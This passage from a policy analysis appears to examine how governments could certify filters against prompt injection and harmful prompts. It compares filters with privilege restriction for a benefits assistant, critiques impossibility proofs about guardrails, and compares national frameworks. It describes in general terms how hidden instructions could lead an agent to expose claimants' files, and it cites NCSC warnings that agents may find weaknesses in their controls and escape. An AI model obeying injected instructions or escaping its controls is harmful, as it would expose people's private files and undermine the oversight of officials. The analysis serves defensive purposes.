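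NIST's outline made almost the opposite comparison a month later. Its discussion of SI-3(8) recommends parsing inputs for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable for software that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings, but it is poor advice for a filter that reads free text, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in countless ways that don't look like a command.

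David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. When the benefits assistant reads a claimant's message, it should be able to open only that claimant's file. When it reads a web page, it should have the privileges of an anonymous user, who can't open any files.

A rough calculation shows why this rule is attractive. If attackers plant 20 hidden instructions a year, a filter that misses 15 percent lets three reach the model. If the model obeys half of those that reach it and each success exposes 10,000 files, the filter alone leaves an average of 15,000 files exposed a year. With restricted privileges, each success exposes one file, so the average would be 10 files a year even without the filter.

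| Safeguards | Successful attacks a year | Files exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100,000 |
| Filter only | 1.5 | 15,000 |
| Filter only, once attackers share a wording that always passes | 10 | 100,000 |
| Restricted privileges only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The third row is the best argument for giving the filter no credit. The filter's benefit can disappear once a single bypass is known, while the limit on files holds however clever the wording is.

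Restricting privileges makes the assistant less useful. A caseworker may want it to compare a web page with a claimant's file, which the rule would forbid. Splitting the task between two models can recover some of that usefulness. A model with no access to files could read the page and return only a date or a yes-or-no answer, which a second model could use with the file. An attacker could still falsify the answer but could not use it to order the second model to send the file anywhere.

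Deterministic safeguards also fail. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the NCSC warned in interim advice in August 2026 that AI agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape. An engineer can also misconfigure a permission as easily as a filter's threshold. A filter is therefore worth having as a second layer.

The NCSC accepts the use of filters but appears not to rely on them in the worst case. David C accepts methods that make injection harder and advises readers to distrust only products that claim to "stop" it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the August advice lists classifiers among the extra safeguards an organization might add when a model's built-in ones are not enough.

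Other governments favor a similar approach. In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre published guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency, CISA, and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The guidance recommends strict privilege controls and limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

This approach suits the injection filter much better than the weapons filter, for which a measured limit may be the only assurance available.

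### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Two recent papers seem to strengthen the case against relying on filters, because they argue that no filter can be perfect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. The paper proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, for any dangerous property that some programs have and others lack.

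The equivalent for a safety filter would be that its miss rate and false alarm rate can't both be zero. Either rate alone can be zero, since a filter that blocks everything has no misses and one that blocks nothing has no false alarms. The theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate, so it rules out certifying that a filter makes no errors, but not certifying that its miss rate is under 10 percent on a specified test.

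The paper also proves that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many of them. This supports the NCSC's warning against blocking known phrases. The proof doesn't apply in the same way to a classifier, which can recognize texts it has never seen.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, takes a different route, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. NIST, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, presented the result in June 2026 as a proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The argument has three steps:

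1. There are infinitely many prompts that a policy should block, because anyone can make a longer one by adding harmless text, such as a question about the weather followed by an instruction to ignore it.
2. Pick a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many harmful prompts, it is therefore true that no program that short can output them.
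3. Suppose a checker could verify this for one of those prompts. A small program could then search through all the harmful prompts and possible proofs until it found the verified one, and output it. The search program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for a large n it is far shorter than n bits. It would have output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction.

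The checker therefore can't verify some true statements about harmful prompts. But the proof does not establish that every filter has a working jailbreak, and a filter that blocks everything, though useless, has none. The unverifiable statements are about the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, while a filter has to decide whether the prompt is harmful. A prompt could be impossible to compress and still obviously ask how to build a bomb. The proof also assumes some way of identifying harmful prompts, because its search program goes through all of them.

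The version for real systems, which limit prompt length, has a further problem. If n is large enough, short programs can output every harmful prompt, so the statement that they can't is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify that statement as satisfying the theorem, but a checker isn't weak for failing to verify a false statement.

The practical evidence is stronger than the proof. Vassilev cites tests in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and expert testers have found ways past even Anthropic's filters. The recommendations are also sound without the theorem. NIST summarizes them as having red teams search constantly for attacks, continuously updating defenses against newly found attacks, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

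Given that aim, an assessor could list on the certificate how many hours skilled testers needed to get past the filter, and at what cost, alongside its miss rate. If the time fell from 500 hours to 20 after an update, the agency would know that the filter had become much easier to get past, even if its miss rate on a fixed test had not changed.

### Cost, false assurance and tuning to the test

The stricter a measured limit is, the more likely it is to reject a filter that should pass. Suppose a benefits agency sets a 1 percent limit on the miss rate and applies it separately to 18 groups of prompts, covering six languages and three styles of wording. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent in every group should pass. But if each group's test allows no misses in 299 prompts, the filter has a 22 percent chance of passing each test and almost no chance of passing all 18.

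Larger tests solve this but require much more labelling. To keep the risk of wrongly passing a bad group at 5 percent and give the good filter an 80 percent chance of passing overall, the assessor would need about 4,200 prompts per group, or 75,000 altogether. If two specialists each spent five minutes on every prompt, labelling would take 12,500 hours, or about six years' work for one person. If the limit were 10 percent and the filter missed 5 percent, about 390 prompts per group would be enough, and labelling would take roughly 1,200 hours.

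Small providers could not afford the stricter test for every product. One solution is to share the cost, which is why FedRAMP exists. NIST or GSA could maintain one set of labelled prompts for all providers, and a company that uses another developer's filter could rely on that developer's results if the version and threshold were the same. Restricting privileges can also be expensive, since it can mean redesigning a product. Vassilev acknowledged in NIST's announcement that continuous searching and updating "may be expensive", but even partial security requires this work.

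A second objection is that a certificate would give false assurance. Officials may read "under 10 percent" as "safe" and give the assistant access to files they would otherwise have withheld. This objection is serious, but leaving the number out doesn't remove the problem, because an official who now sees only that SI-10 is "satisfied" may be just as reassured by much less information. A certificate could reduce the danger by listing the date and the attacks and languages tested, and by warning that the result does not limit what a determined attacker can do.

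Tuning a filter to the test is harder to prevent. Keeping the test prompts secret helps, but a provider that submits a new version every week can keep the versions that pass and gradually fit the filter to prompts the provider has never seen.

The tester can detect whether a filter has been tuned to old prompts by replacing some of the prompts for each test. Suppose a tuned filter misses 1 percent of the old prompts but 15 percent of new ones. In a test with 320 old prompts and 80 new ones, it would miss about 3 of the old and 12 of the new. The combined miss rate would be only 3.8 percent, but the gap between the two groups would reveal the tuning. The new prompts need to be about as difficult as the old ones, or the gap might only show that the testers had become better at writing prompts.

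NIST recommends training on known attacks, so a scheme shouldn't discourage it. The tester could publish the old prompts after each round for every provider to train on, and base the certificate only on new ones. This would make the test more expensive, because someone has to keep writing and labelling prompts, but the published prompts would help providers improve their filters.

A provider can't tune a file permission to a test the way it can tune a filter, because the assessor can read the rule and check every route to the file. For an injection filter, an official would do well to settle the permissions first and treat the measured miss rate as information about the remaining risk.

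### The adaptations compared

| Adaptation | Error threshold | Evidence | Treatment of change | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlay for predictive AI (outline) | The organization sets its own metrics | Proof of meeting the metrics | Analyze effects on model behavior; scan again after significant changes | No |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | None | The organization's own review of outcomes | Part of general risk management | No |
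| US defense AI guide | None; refers to other documents | Model test results in the authorization package | Retest the model after fixes to the underlying system | The guide is advisory; authorization is mandatory |
| US defense continuous authorization | None for filters; an official could set one | Continuous monitoring data | Updates proceed while the data remain satisfactory | Only for systems authorized this way |
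| Germany's AIC4, with C5 | The provider sets its own requirements | Independent auditor's report | Continued checks after release | AIC4 no; C5 in some sectors |
| Australia's Information Security Manual | None | Assessor's finding that the control is in place | Ongoing monitoring of systems and controls | Yes, for most federal bodies |
| NCSC advice and the joint guidance on agents | None | Threat models, logs and monitoring | Regularly reassess how much autonomy the system needs | No |
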